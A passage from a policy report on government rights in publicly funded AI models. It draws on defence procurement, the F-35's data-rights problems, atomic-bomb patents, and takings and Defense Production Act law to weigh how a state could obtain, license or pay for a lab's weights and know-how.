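Because the parties negotiate who owns what, two projects with the same public funding could end up with different owners. This flexibility makes sense when one project relies almost entirely on a company's model and another on decades of laboratory data. But a company that already has a powerful model, money and experienced lawyers will probably get better terms than a small university group.

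Collaborators also need to keep the documents consistent, because the sample's order of priority does not include the project agreement. Team members should not be able to take away rights that the company has promised to the department, but a carelessly written project agreement could still assign model weights to one partner while the company licenses them as its own. It would be safer to list each important artifact in advance, including checkpoints and adapters, and name its owner.

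The agreements also contain a two-year US-first rule. Foreign entities need a waiver to participate, and all work must take place in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise in writing. These terms would have to change before several countries could base a joint project on the sample.

### Genesis-Science-1

In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a series of open-weight models for science, whose weights anyone can download. The department is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee AI, an American company that already makes open-weight models. Arcee's largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.

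The Department of Energy called the models a "shared public asset", but that phrase does not establish that the public owns them. The announcement does not state the model's licence, the amount of public funding or who holds title. The initiative's website refers to "Arcee's Genesis-Science-1" (Department of Energy, 2026). If Arcee owned the model and released it under a permissive licence, researchers could run and modify it without the department owning it.

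The plan to collect training material from universities, companies and laboratories further complicates ownership. Applicants propose terms of use for their material, and reviewers check the rights to it before accepting it. In return, selected contributors receive credit and early access for evaluation. The first deadline for training data was 14 August, and further rounds are planned about every three months.

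The organisers will have to make sure that all these permissions allow them to release the weights. If a publisher lets them use its journal articles only for non-commercial research, they might have to leave the articles out or restrict the model's licence. They could not easily remove the articles' influence after training. Standard terms for contributors would be simpler, although some owners of valuable data might then refuse to take part.

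### Models funded by other governments

Other governments have also funded model training, usually by supplying computing power. They have mostly sought to have the model released rather than to own it. The table shows who issues the license for each model. This is a good indication of who claims to own the model, but it does not prove that copyright exists in the weights.

| Programme | Public support | Who licenses the model | Release terms |
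|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's sovereign model programme | About 530 billion won planned for chips, data and staff | The company leading each team | Open weights, with licences that differ by company |
| IndiaAI Mission's support for Sarvam AI | 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, with a subsidy of about 990 million rupees | Sarvam | Open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| EU's Large AI Grand Challenge | €1 million and 8 million hours of chip time, shared by four companies | The winning companies | An open licence for non-commercial use, or publication of research findings |
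| Switzerland's Apertus | About 6 million hours of chip time for the largest version, on a public supercomputer | The public institutions that built it | Weights, code and training checkpoints under Apache 2.0 |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material, including commercially. It gives the government something close to unlimited rights in the files it covers, but it gives everyone else the same rights, including the developer's competitors.

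In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build AI models, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and planned to eliminate some teams at regular reviews. It required Korean companies to develop the models independently. In January 2026 the ministry ruled out Naver Cloud's model for using pre-trained components from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

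The Korean approach reduces disputes over background property, because a team that trains from scratch does not build on another company's weights. But it gives up the savings from using an existing model. A government that hired a frontier lab would face a harder choice, because the lab's earlier checkpoints and training methods would be among the main reasons for hiring it.

India's government supported the company Sarvam as part of a wider AI programme costing about 104 billion rupees. In 2026, Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It remained their developer and licensor, while the public received the weights. This is a reasonable exchange if the government mainly wants local businesses and researchers to have a capable model in Indian languages. But it gives the state much less influence over later models that Sarvam trains using what it learned from the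 project.

The EU's first competition, in 2024, allowed the narrowest release of the four. A winner could limit its open licence to non-commercial use, or publish its findings instead of the model. Published findings may help other engineers, but a public authority cannot run a model it does not have. The EU has since opened a Frontier AI Grand Challenge for an open model with at least 400 billion parameters.

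Apertus, released in September 2025, differs from the other models because public institutions built it. The federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and published the weights, training code, intermediate checkpoints and data preparation methods. Outsiders can therefore study how the model developed and reproduce much more of the work than they could with the weights alone. The public sector also kept the staff who trained it, so Switzerland did not have to buy their know-how from a contractor.

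Open release works well for models that a government is happy for anyone to have, but poorly for a frontier model that it wants to keep secret or share only with selected partners. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor the government can reliably get them back. A government that wanted its own rights without a public release would have to write them into the funding agreement and require the developer to deliver the files.

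## Why can a government hold rights and still depend on the contractor?

A government can obtain broad rights in a technology, and even a copy of it, and still need the contractor to keep it working. To do this without the contractor, the government also needs up-to-date technical information, people who understand it, and the equipment to use it. US weapons programmes have often lacked at least one of these.

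In September 2025 GAO reported on five such programmes and found "vendor lock" in all of them. The military had to hire the original manufacturer for maintenance because it lacked the data, or the rights to the data, to do the work itself or hire someone else. The Pentagon had earlier surveyed more than 200 programmes. Half of those that responded had gaps in data or data rights that hindered competition or in-house repair. Most had failed to close the gaps, and nearly half thought the contractor's price for the missing material was unreasonable.

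A government can't use rights that its officials don't know it has. The Air Force built a program to search its old contracts and found that the government already had unrestricted rights to a troublesome part of the F-15 fighter. An office with poor records may buy the same rights twice. Checking the data that contractors deliver also takes skilled staff. In the Navy's F/A-18 programme, two people examine a 5% sample of each data delivery and reject 80% of deliveries because the contractor has labelled them improperly.

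Hiring another company doesn't always help. When a crane motor failed on a Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, the Navy turned to an experienced ship-repair firm. The firm would not replace the motor without the manufacturer present, so the ship waited two and a half weeks.

### The F-35

The best-documented case is the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft and Pratt & Whitney builds its engine. When the programme began in the late 1990s, DoD decided not to buy the aircraft's technical data, according to GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023). Officials wanted to save money and to make the contractors responsible for maintenance problems.

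The plan was reasonable, since a customer that pays for working aircraft should not need to know how to repair them as long as the contractor performs well. But it left DoD with little it could do if the contractor performed badly, because nobody else had the information to take over the work.

By 2023 contractors led seven of the twelve areas of F-35 support, including supply, training and maintenance planning. Officials said the government provided only the labour and the buildings at the military's own repair depots. Mechanics could not repair much of their ground equipment, such as the carts that cool parked aircraft, because the designs were proprietary. Manuals for the older F-15 and F-16 explain how each system works, which helps mechanics diagnose faults the manuals do not list. F-35 mechanics at one base had so little of this information that they relied on contractor staff for jobs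 they were otherwise qualified to do. Military instructors also had too little of it to write good courses.

GAO had warned DoD about this in 2014 and recommended a long-term intellectual property strategy that would identify which data rights the government had, which data it still needed and what that data would cost. DoD agreed, but the programme did not release a strategy until July 2025, and GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) still lists the recommendation as not fully implemented. Meanwhile, according to programme officials, many projects to help mechanics do more repairs themselves never started, because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers took too long. In March 2025 the programme was still buying an illustrated list of the aircraft's parts. Mechanics could not repair serious corrosion without contractors, and there were not enough contractors.

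Between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, the share of time that US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time they could fly all of them fell from 38% to 25%. Missing data was one cause, but the programme also bought too few spare parts, was slow to build repair depots and accepted new aircraft whose software was not ready. GAO does not estimate how much of the decline is due to missing data.

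The effect on cost is also uncertain. Between 2018 and 2020, the estimated lifetime cost of one category of F-35 support rose by $68 billion, or 61%, and officials attributed the increase to continued reliance on contractor labour. But when DoD compared four ways of dividing the work between contractors and government in 2021, it found no significant difference in lifetime cost, which it attributed partly to the study's limited scope. By then the government also lacked the data it would have needed to run the work itself, so the study provides little evidence of what buying the data in the 1990s would have saved.

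In June 2025 the F-35 programme office began a recovery plan that calls for about $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031. The plan addresses every major problem GAO had identified except access to technical data, although officials say it includes some money for data. Congress has ordered the Air Force and Navy to take over managing F-35 support by October 2027. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, DoD aimed to transfer responsibility for technical data by the end of 2028 but had not decided whether the government or the contractor would then lead that work.

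Montalbano (2024) reported in *Lessons learned from F-35* that the Air Force had changed its approach to new aircraft and would buy intellectual property rights in its future weapon systems.

### Records on the contractor's computers

The F-35 programme has a similar problem with software. It receives data from Lockheed's computer systems as fixed copies, which are often out of date by the time officials review them. To see the current version, the programme pays for access to those systems. So the government can have a valid licence to a document and a copy of it, but be unable to rely on that copy for a repair if the contractor has since changed the design.

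Contractors also lead support for the F-35's information technology. DoD plans to move that responsibility to the military services by the end of 2028, but as of March 2026 it had not decided who would run the systems afterwards or what intellectual property they would need. If DoD obtained the code without the people who maintain it, the services would have a working program at first but would slowly lose the ability to change it safely.

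### The right to repair

Some members of Congress want to reduce this dependence through "right to repair" proposals, which would give the military better access to the information it needs to maintain its equipment. In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a version into its annual defence bill, and the White House supported the idea in broad terms. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, promoted it using the example of a fin from a Black Hawk helicopter's fuel tank. The supplier charged $14,000 for a replacement, while the Army had scanned the part and printed a prototype for $3,000, according to CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench*.

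The Atlantic Council noted that negotiators removed the provisions from the final bill that December, despite reported support from President Trump, Pentagon officials and members of both parties. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) attributes their removal to defence contractors.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Sheehy, a Republican, tried again in 2026. Their provision would expand access to repair materials, penalise companies that falsely claim restrictions, and let the military hire firms other than the manufacturer for repairs in wartime and other emergencies. In the House, Maggie Goodlander and Pat Harrigan sponsored a similar measure, which Harrigan's office said would let DoD get critical data without going through "contractor monopolies" (Ripon Advance, *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved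 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

General Bradford Gering, the second-ranking Marine, told the Senate that a control panel in an amphibious vehicle costs about $3,041 to replace and takes eight months to come back from the contractor, but a trained Marine with the right part could fix it in about four hours. He also said a replacement antenna mast could cost up to $5,644 and take more than seven months. Marines designed their own, which they can build in ten hours for $10, probably not counting labor. Gering said that government-purpose rights in the underlying data would improve readiness and lower costs. To use those rights, the Marines would also need the contractor to deliver the data.

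Contractors and their supporters reply that forced disclosure would discourage investment. *Defense Right to Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that companies that spend their own money on defence technology, much of which also has commercial uses, must keep ownership of it. ITIF calls the legislation "a solution in search of a problem". Aerospace America's *Protecting Innovation While Enabling Readiness* warns that companies may hold back their best technology if the government can pass their secrets to third parties, even for systems developed without public money. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* adds that a law that went too far could drive away new suppliers, including makers of drones and AI.

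GAO and the Marines have reported problems, so ITIF is wrong that there is nothing to solve. The warning about investment is more serious. A company that developed a part privately may have priced it low because it expected to earn money from repairs, and would have to charge more upfront if it lost that income. But higher upfront prices would at least let officials compare the full cost of rival bids. The argument about investment is also weaker where the government paid for the development.

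Some smaller firms disagree with the large contractors. Senator Warren's office noted in its *Letter to National Defense Industrial Association Debunking Myths About Right to Repair* that more than 300 small businesses had asked Congress to pass the 2025 provisions so that they could compete for repair work. In *Trade Secrecy and the Government’s Right To Repair*, Rowe and Kearby argue that the interests of DoD and its contractors are compatible, and that trade secret law already has tools for controlled disclosure that both have failed to use.

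The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. The Senate bill failed to reach the floor in a 50–46 vote, but by mid-September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text, according to POGO, a government watchdog group. Robertson (2026), in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, reported that both versions endorsed a right to repair and that some form of it would probably become law. But the 2025 provisions had failed at the same stage, and Jovovic (2026), in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate*, still called the issue contentious on 28 October.

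A similar law for AI would face stronger objections. Frontier labs have developed most of their technology with private money and have many other customers, so they could turn down a government contract more easily than a company that mainly makes fighter aircraft.

### How a lab could keep control of a model

Buying access through an interface leaves a government with the least control, because it has no copy of the weights to run when the contract ends. The lab may also replace the model during the contract, and the agency must then retest whatever it built on the old one. A contract can require notice of such changes or promise that a version will stay available for a set period. If the lab breaks that promise, the agency can sue for money but still cannot run the model.

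The Marines could copy an antenna mast because they could measure one, but an agency can't measure a model's weights through an interface. The agency could train a different model to imitate the original's answers, though the lab's terms may forbid this, and the imitation would probably be weaker in areas that the agency's questions didn't cover.

A government that receives the weights is in a much better position than one that uses the model through an account, because the lab can close the account but cannot take back a copy on a disconnected government network. But the government still needs inference code and enough suitable chips to serve all its users. Labs often write this code for particular chips and spend months making it fast. With simpler code, the same model might be too slow or expensive for daily use.

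The government would also have to monitor the model for errors, misuse and attacks. Labs often do this with separate systems that screen questions and answers, which an order for "the weights" would not include. The government could have the lab do the monitoring, but the lab would then learn how the government uses the model. To do it alone, the government would need its own specialists, who may not recognise a problem that the lab has already seen with other customers.

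Like the fixed copies of F-35 data, delivered weights go out of date. The model will keep working, but it will fall behind the lab's newer models and may contain flaws the lab has since corrected. If their licence allowed changes, government engineers could fine-tune the model to add recent information or improve it at a particular task, but producing a substantially more capable successor is much harder.

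To build a successor model, the government would need training code, data, far more computing power and a team that knows how to use them. Without that knowledge, its engineers would be much like the F-35 mechanics whose manuals list repairs without explaining how the aircraft works. The engineers might eventually work out how to train a successor, but the lab could have trained several more models by then.

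#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic raised the question of how much control a lab keeps over a model after licensing it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that officials had threatened to make the company remove its limits by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

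Anthropic told the courts that it could not change or switch off a model already running on the military's classified systems. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court accepted the government's argument and upheld the designation by two votes to one. In August a federal court in California had ruled against the government on a parallel designation under a different law, which it found to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case on 13 October, according to The Next Web. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

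Both sides can be partly right about control. A lab may be unable to reach a model on a closed network, but the training it did still affects which requests the model refuses. The lab also develops the next version and can decline to supply it. A government that wants to change a model's behaviour on its own needs the weights, permission to modify them, and people who can do so without damaging the model's other abilities.

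### Ways to reduce the dependence

A government can negotiate options to buy further data, code or weights later at an agreed price. The best time to do this is while several companies are still competing. The Army tried for years to get unlimited rights in the data for its Stryker armoured vehicle and failed. In 2024 it signed a five-year support contract with the manufacturer, without competition, for about $534 million. But when it bought a new gun system for the same vehicle, it scored bidders higher for offering broader data rights, and it obtained a complete set of data for the system and its installation.

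Options are harder to price for AI because neither side knows at the outset how good the model will be, and a lab that expects a breakthrough will charge a lot for the option. The agency also has to name everything it might want, including later checkpoints and training code. Deferred ordering, which lets an agency order material after the main delivery, helps only with material that the clause covers and the lab still has.

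When the F/A-18 programme ordered its last aircraft, it reached a compromise by buying a full set of technical data in three categories. The government can share the first freely. It may give the second to another firm only after the manufacturer has had the first chance to do certain work, such as making new parts. The third consists of 20 sensitive specifications that only a few officials may see on request. An AI contract could similarly let an agency share its evaluation results freely, give the lab the first chance to do any further training, and allow a few officials to inspect the most secret training methods.

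Escrow means depositing material with a neutral third party, which releases it if a stated event occurs, usually the supplier's bankruptcy or its failure to support the product. A lab might accept this more readily than immediate delivery. But deposits are often incomplete or out of date, and customers don't find out until they need them. A government should therefore require a new deposit with each major version and have engineers prove, on computers outside the lab, that they can run the model from the deposited files alone. The release conditions matter just as much, because a rich lab is unlikely to go bankrupt but could disagree with the government over military uses. The lab could also ask a court to block the release during the dispute. US bankruptcy law already lets a customer keep using licensed technology if the supplier's estate abandons the contract, but the customer cannot make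 the estate provide updates.

Keeping a copy on government computers avoids a fight over release, but the government must then pay for chips even when they sit idle and protect the weights from theft as well as the lab would. It should also use the copy regularly for real work, because staff who have never operated the model will struggle to take over in an emergency.

A second qualified supplier is a company that can take over the work if the first one stops. Qualifying a second supplier for a part usually means giving a rival the drawings and letting it practise making the part. A lab would strongly resist giving its weights and training methods to a competitor, and the competitor might need many months to learn to use them. It would often be cheaper to keep a different lab's model in service and make sure the agency's software works with both. The second model will make different mistakes,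 so the agency has to test it separately for each important use. This arrangement protects the agency's services, but it does not give the government more control over the first lab's technology.

Staff exchange is the only one of these remedies aimed mainly at know-how. Government engineers would need to stay at the lab for a full training run, since much of the useful knowledge comes from dealing with failures as they happen. The government would have to keep those engineers, who could earn far more at a lab, and give them enough serious work to stay competent. If they later worked on a government project with a different company, confidentiality agreements might prevent them from using what they had learned at the lab, so the contract should say which later government work they may do.

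## When can a state take technology it did not pay for?

Price options, escrow and staff exchanges require the contractor's consent. If a lab refuses to share its background property, a government may still have the legal power to use, restrict or acquire it. The United States faced this problem when it built the atomic bomb, because scientists had made some of the essential inventions before the government hired them.

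### Patents on the atomic bomb

Picker (2014) describes two standard patent clauses used by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that ran the early atomic research. The "long form" let a contractor keep title and gave the government a licence. The "short form" let the government decide who would own each invention. For the bomb, the agency's head, Vannevar Bush, and the project's military commander, General Leslie Groves, wanted the government to own everything, and President Roosevelt supported them.

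DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs and agreed that the government would own the inventions. It accepted these terms because critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War. A frontier lab would find them much harder to accept because AI is its whole business, whereas DuPont could go back to making nylon.

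Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* reports that by January 1947 the Manhattan Project's patent staff had recorded more than 5,600 inventions and filed about 2,100 secret patent applications. Officials wanted the patents mainly for control. They worried that a scientist who owned a key patent might use it to influence atomic policy, or that an outsider might patent something first. The physicist Leo Szilard, who invented the first reactor with Enrico Fermi, tried to use his patent rights to gain more say in the project. Leslie Groves, the project's director, told him to sign them over or leave, and he signed.

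The government had less power over work that people had finished before they had a government contract. Glenn Seaborg's team at the University of California had done most of its basic research on plutonium before it had one, so the contract clauses did not cover that research. The inventors, the university and the government disputed ownership of the patents for about a decade, until the government paid the inventors $100,000 each. Wellerstein thinks this was far below the patents' commercial value. *For Slow Neutrons, Slow Pay* (Turchetti 2006) recounts Fermi's similar dispute over royalties for a process for slowing neutrons that his group in Rome had patented.

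French physicists had also applied for US patents on reactors. Bush had the applications kept secret, which postponed any dispute over ownership or payment. In 1959, courts were still considering whether the patents were valid, according to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data.

Secrecy and government ownership of the plants did much more than patents to stop others from building an atomic bomb. Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) describes patents as inadequate in hindsight for controlling such a weapon, although they seemed useful while the technology was new and almost unregulated.

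### The Atomic Energy Acts

In 1946 Congress gave the government powers that did not depend on contracts. The Atomic Energy Act barred patents on inventions useful only for making nuclear material or atomic weapons, and it cancelled existing ones, with compensation for their owners. The new Atomic Energy Commission could declare patents on other atomic inventions "affected with the public interest" and license them to other companies, which would pay the owners a royalty.

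By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but few would invest in an industry where they could own so little. That year's Atomic Energy Act allowed patents on civilian uses and on ways of making nuclear material. It kept the ban on patenting inventions useful only in weapons, and that ban still applies. The ban is easy to avoid, however. The government later obtained a patent on part of the Nagasaki bomb's trigger by describing it as a general-purpose electrical switch.

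The 1954 Act gave the government title to atomic inventions made under the commission's contracts unless the commission waived its claim. It also kept compulsory licensing of important civilian patents for five years. President Eisenhower had worried that the few companies with government contracts would turn their early access into a monopoly. Congress extended the period several times, but the power does not cover patents that inventors applied for after August 1979.

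A government that gave one AI lab exclusive access to public data or computing power would have the same worry. But neither compulsory patent licences nor march-in rights would give competitors the lab's code, weights or know-how.

### Using patents and copyrights without permission

Section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code lets the government and contractors working for it use any US patent or copyright without the owner's permission. The owner can't stop the use and can only sue the government for compensation. The awards for the Korean War stamp and the Navy's extra software installations both came from such claims.

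The contractor must be acting for the government and with its authorisation or consent. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors*, by the law firm Wiley, says courts have usually read both conditions broadly. Renner Otto's *The Immunity of Government Contractors for Patent Infringement* describes *Arlton v. AeroVironment*, which the Federal Circuit decided on 4 February 2026. Two brothers with a patent on small unmanned helicopters sued the company that built one for NASA to fly on Mars. The court held that the company was protected even when it demonstrated a helicopter to potential investors, because it made no commercial profit and offered nothing for sale. Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* calls this "an eminent domain-like power over patents".

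Under section 1498, the government could hire one lab to train a model with another lab's patented method and pay the patent owner later. If it lawfully had a copy of a lab's training code, it could also copy and run the code beyond the terms of its copyright licence. But the section does not require anyone to hand over code, and it does not cover trade secrets. It would be of little use for weights, which may have no copyright and which a lab normally keeps on its own servers. No published decision appears to apply the section to a model's weights.

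Agencies have been reluctant to use this power even for ordinary patents. Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, counts at least four attempts since 2001 to persuade them to use it for drugs. The agencies opposed all of them, partly because nobody knew how much compensation a court would award. Morten and Duan (2020) argue in *Who's Afraid of Section 1498* that the government should be more willing to use it in pandemics and other national crises.

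### Secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if publishing it would harm national security, and it will not grant the patent while the order lasts. Each order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but officials can keep renewing it. The Manhattan Project applied for a patent on a method related to uranium enrichment in September 1945, and the Patent Office granted it in July 2004. The owner can claim compensation for losses from the order and for any government use of the invention.

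An order could stop a lab from publishing a training method it had tried to patent. It would not transfer ownership or give the government the lab's code or weights. A lab could avoid the risk of an order by keeping the method as a trade secret and never applying for a patent.

Officials can't classify a private lab's weights at will. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, limits classification to information that the government owns, controls, produces, or has others produce for it. This might cover weights trained under a government contract, but normally not weights that a lab trained for its own customers.

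Nuclear weapons are an exception. The government interprets the Atomic Energy Act as restricting information about their design even when a private person works it out independently. In 1979 it used the Act to get a court order temporarily stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A model that could design a nuclear weapon might raise the same issue, but *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranks the Act among the less promising sources of power over AI.

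### Eminent domain

Eminent domain is a government's power to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. It is best known as a way to take land, but it can extend to intangible property. In 1982 California's Supreme Court held that the city of Oakland could in principle take a football team, the Raiders, although the city eventually lost on other grounds.

The president needs authority from Congress to take property. In *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no law authorised it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally gave the president power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

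Section 3816 of Title 50, an older seizure power that is still law, lets the president place orders for "articles or materials" for the exclusive use of the armed forces with a factory or other facility that can produce them. If the owner refuses, the president can take over the facility. The law requires fair payment. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and a lab could argue that model weights, which are a file of numbers, are neither articles nor materials. No court appears to have considered the point.

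Congress could pass a law that explicitly required a lab to deliver copies of its weights, code and training records. It could also take over the company. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of major AI firms. Law professor Somin (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that the proposal would violate the Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. According to the Cato Institute (2026), which agrees with him, he also says that calling the transfer a tax would not solve the problem.

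That objection would not apply if the government paid a fair price. Buying control of the company would also give the government more than a copy of the weights, because the company owns the code and data and employs the people who know how to use them.

### The Defense Production Act

The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA). Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I of the Act gives the government two main powers. Under the first, the government regularly requires companies to fill defence orders before others, and it may also be able to make a company accept new contracts. The second lets it allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary, but it has rarely used this power since the Korean War.

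An agency could use the priority power to get faster access to a model that a lab already sells, but a demand for the weights would be harder to justify. Under the DPA regulations, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A lab that sells only access to its model could argue that it has never supplied the weights.

The government could reasonably reply that the Act defines "materials" to include products and the "technical information" needed to use them. If a lab has already installed its model on a classified network, the government could also reasonably say that it was only asking for an existing product on different terms. This second argument would be weaker for training code, which is further from anything that a lab normally sells.

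The government could not easily use the DPA's information-gathering power to obtain a model. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order to make companies report on their training runs, safety tests and weights, but such reports do not give the government a working copy. President Trump later revoked the order.

No court has decided whether the Defense Production Act covers model weights or training code. The administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Act against Anthropic within days, according to Lawfare. Such a threat can still be effective, because the Act carries criminal penalties and a company may prefer to negotiate.

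The power may not last. Most of the DPA was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) proposed moving the date to 11 December as part of a stopgap spending law. Congress passed that law by large majorities, and it was in force by early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the final text kept the extension, Congress must act again by 11 December to keep those provisions in force.

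A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president would then have to declare an emergency before using Title I against a lab in a contract dispute. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

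### Why trade secrets count as property

A lab relies mainly on trade secrecy to protect its weights, so its claim to compensation depends heavily on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) secret test data to register its pesticides, and the EPA wanted to use the data when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause, because an owner can sell them or place them in trust like other property, and their value depends on the right to keep others out.

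Whether the EPA owed compensation depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. The law guaranteed confidentiality for data submitted from 1972 to 1978, so using or disclosing them could be a taking. After 1978, the law stated what the EPA might do with companies' data, so Monsanto could no longer reasonably expect secrecy. It had also submitted the data voluntarily in return for permission to sell a dangerous product.

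This distinction matters for AI because most labs trained their current models when no law required them to hand over the weights. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a company may have a stronger claim if a disclosure rule covers information it developed before the rule existed. A government would therefore have a better case for access to future models if it announced the terms before labs trained them.

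#### When a condition is not a taking

The government can usually attach conditions to a contract or grant because a company is free to refuse the money. If a lab agreed to deliver its model's weights in return for public computing power, it could hardly claim later that the government had taken them. MBHB thinks similar reasoning might protect the government in the Harvard patent dispute.

The government's power is less clear when it controls access to a whole market. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins that it required growers to hand over as a condition of selling the rest of their crop. The Court distinguished the case from *Monsanto* because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants. If Congress required every lab to hand over its weights before it could offer a chatbot to the public,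 the courts would have to decide whether permission to offer one is a special benefit, like the permission to sell pesticide in *Monsanto*. The answer might differ between an ordinary chatbot and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Would a forced transfer of weights be lawful?

Lawyers disagree about two separate issues: whether current law authorises a forced transfer, and whether the government would have to pay for it.

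The government's best argument that it has the authority is the broad wording of the DPA's allocation power. Rozenshtein thinks this wording arguably favours the government if it wants an existing model without the lab's contractual restrictions. But he cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to make companies supply products they do not ordinarily make. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers from ambiguous laws, and it struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis.

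If the government demanded that a lab retrain its model, the lab could also object under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It could argue that its training decisions express its values and that the government was forcing it to express different ones. That argument is weaker if the government only wants a copy of the existing weights, because the lab would not have to change or say anything.

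*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains why labs could bring strong claims for compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made the ingredients in tobacco products public. One judge in the majority reasoned that disclosure would be automatically a taking because it would destroy the secret completely. The other preferred a balancing test, like the one a court might apply if the government forced Harvard to license its patents.

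Musser writes mainly about public disclosure. If the government took a copy of a lab's weights and kept it secret, the lab could still sell access to the same model. The government would argue that this destroys very little, and would ask the court to apply the balancing test. But the lab could reply that the EPA's internal use of Monsanto's data was enough for a taking, and that the lab had lost its right to decide who has a copy.

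Musser also points out that governments do not always have to pay for property they take in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies for depots in Manila that the US Army had blown up to keep the Japanese from using them, though the Army had paid for the fuel it used. The precedents are therefore more useful to a government that wants to destroy a dangerous model than to one that wants to run it.

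The argument that the government lacks authority to force a transfer is stronger than the argument based on compensation. Without a clearer law, a court could well block an order to hand over weights that a lab does not supply to anyone. If Congress passed such a law and let labs claim compensation, the Takings Clause would probably affect how much the government pays more than whether it can get the weights.

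### What would the government have to pay?

Courts usually define just compensation as fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. They measure what the owner lost, even if the government gained much more. They also exclude any increase in value caused by the government's urgent need, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat that the Army took during the Second World War.

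Frontier weights have no ordinary market price, because labs rarely sell copies of their best models. A court could value the weights by what it would cost to train the model again, what similar companies pay for licences, or how much the lab expected to earn. These methods could give very different values.

Suppose a lab spent $3 billion training a model, including failed runs, and expects it to earn $8 billion in profit before a better one replaces it. The government then takes a copy, uses it only for defence and keeps it secret. The lab keeps its other customers, so its loss might be only the $600 million the Pentagon would have paid for access. If the copy leaked and competitors began selling the same model, the loss could approach $8 billion. It could be larger still if competitors learned enough from the weights to improve their next models.

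Expectations about profits can also change quickly. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, suggests that investors might decide the companies have no financial value, and that the government should then turn them into national laboratories. A government that waited for such a collapse would pay much less for the companies, but some of their best engineers might have left by then.

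If the government took over a lab's operations and not just a copy of its model, it would probably owe compensation for more than equipment and files. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army took over an Omaha laundry for more than three years, and the company lost its customers. The Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation for the value of the customer routes as well as the building and machines. A lab that lost its customers during a government takeover could make a similar claim.

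Musser recommends arbitration to set the price, as in the pesticide law that the Supreme Court considered in *Monsanto*. An arbitrator with technical advisers could examine training costs and sales forecasts in private, and courts would be less likely to strike down the whole law. The arbitrator would still have to predict how long the model would stay competitive, and the lab would have most of the relevant information.

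## How do international projects divide intellectual property?

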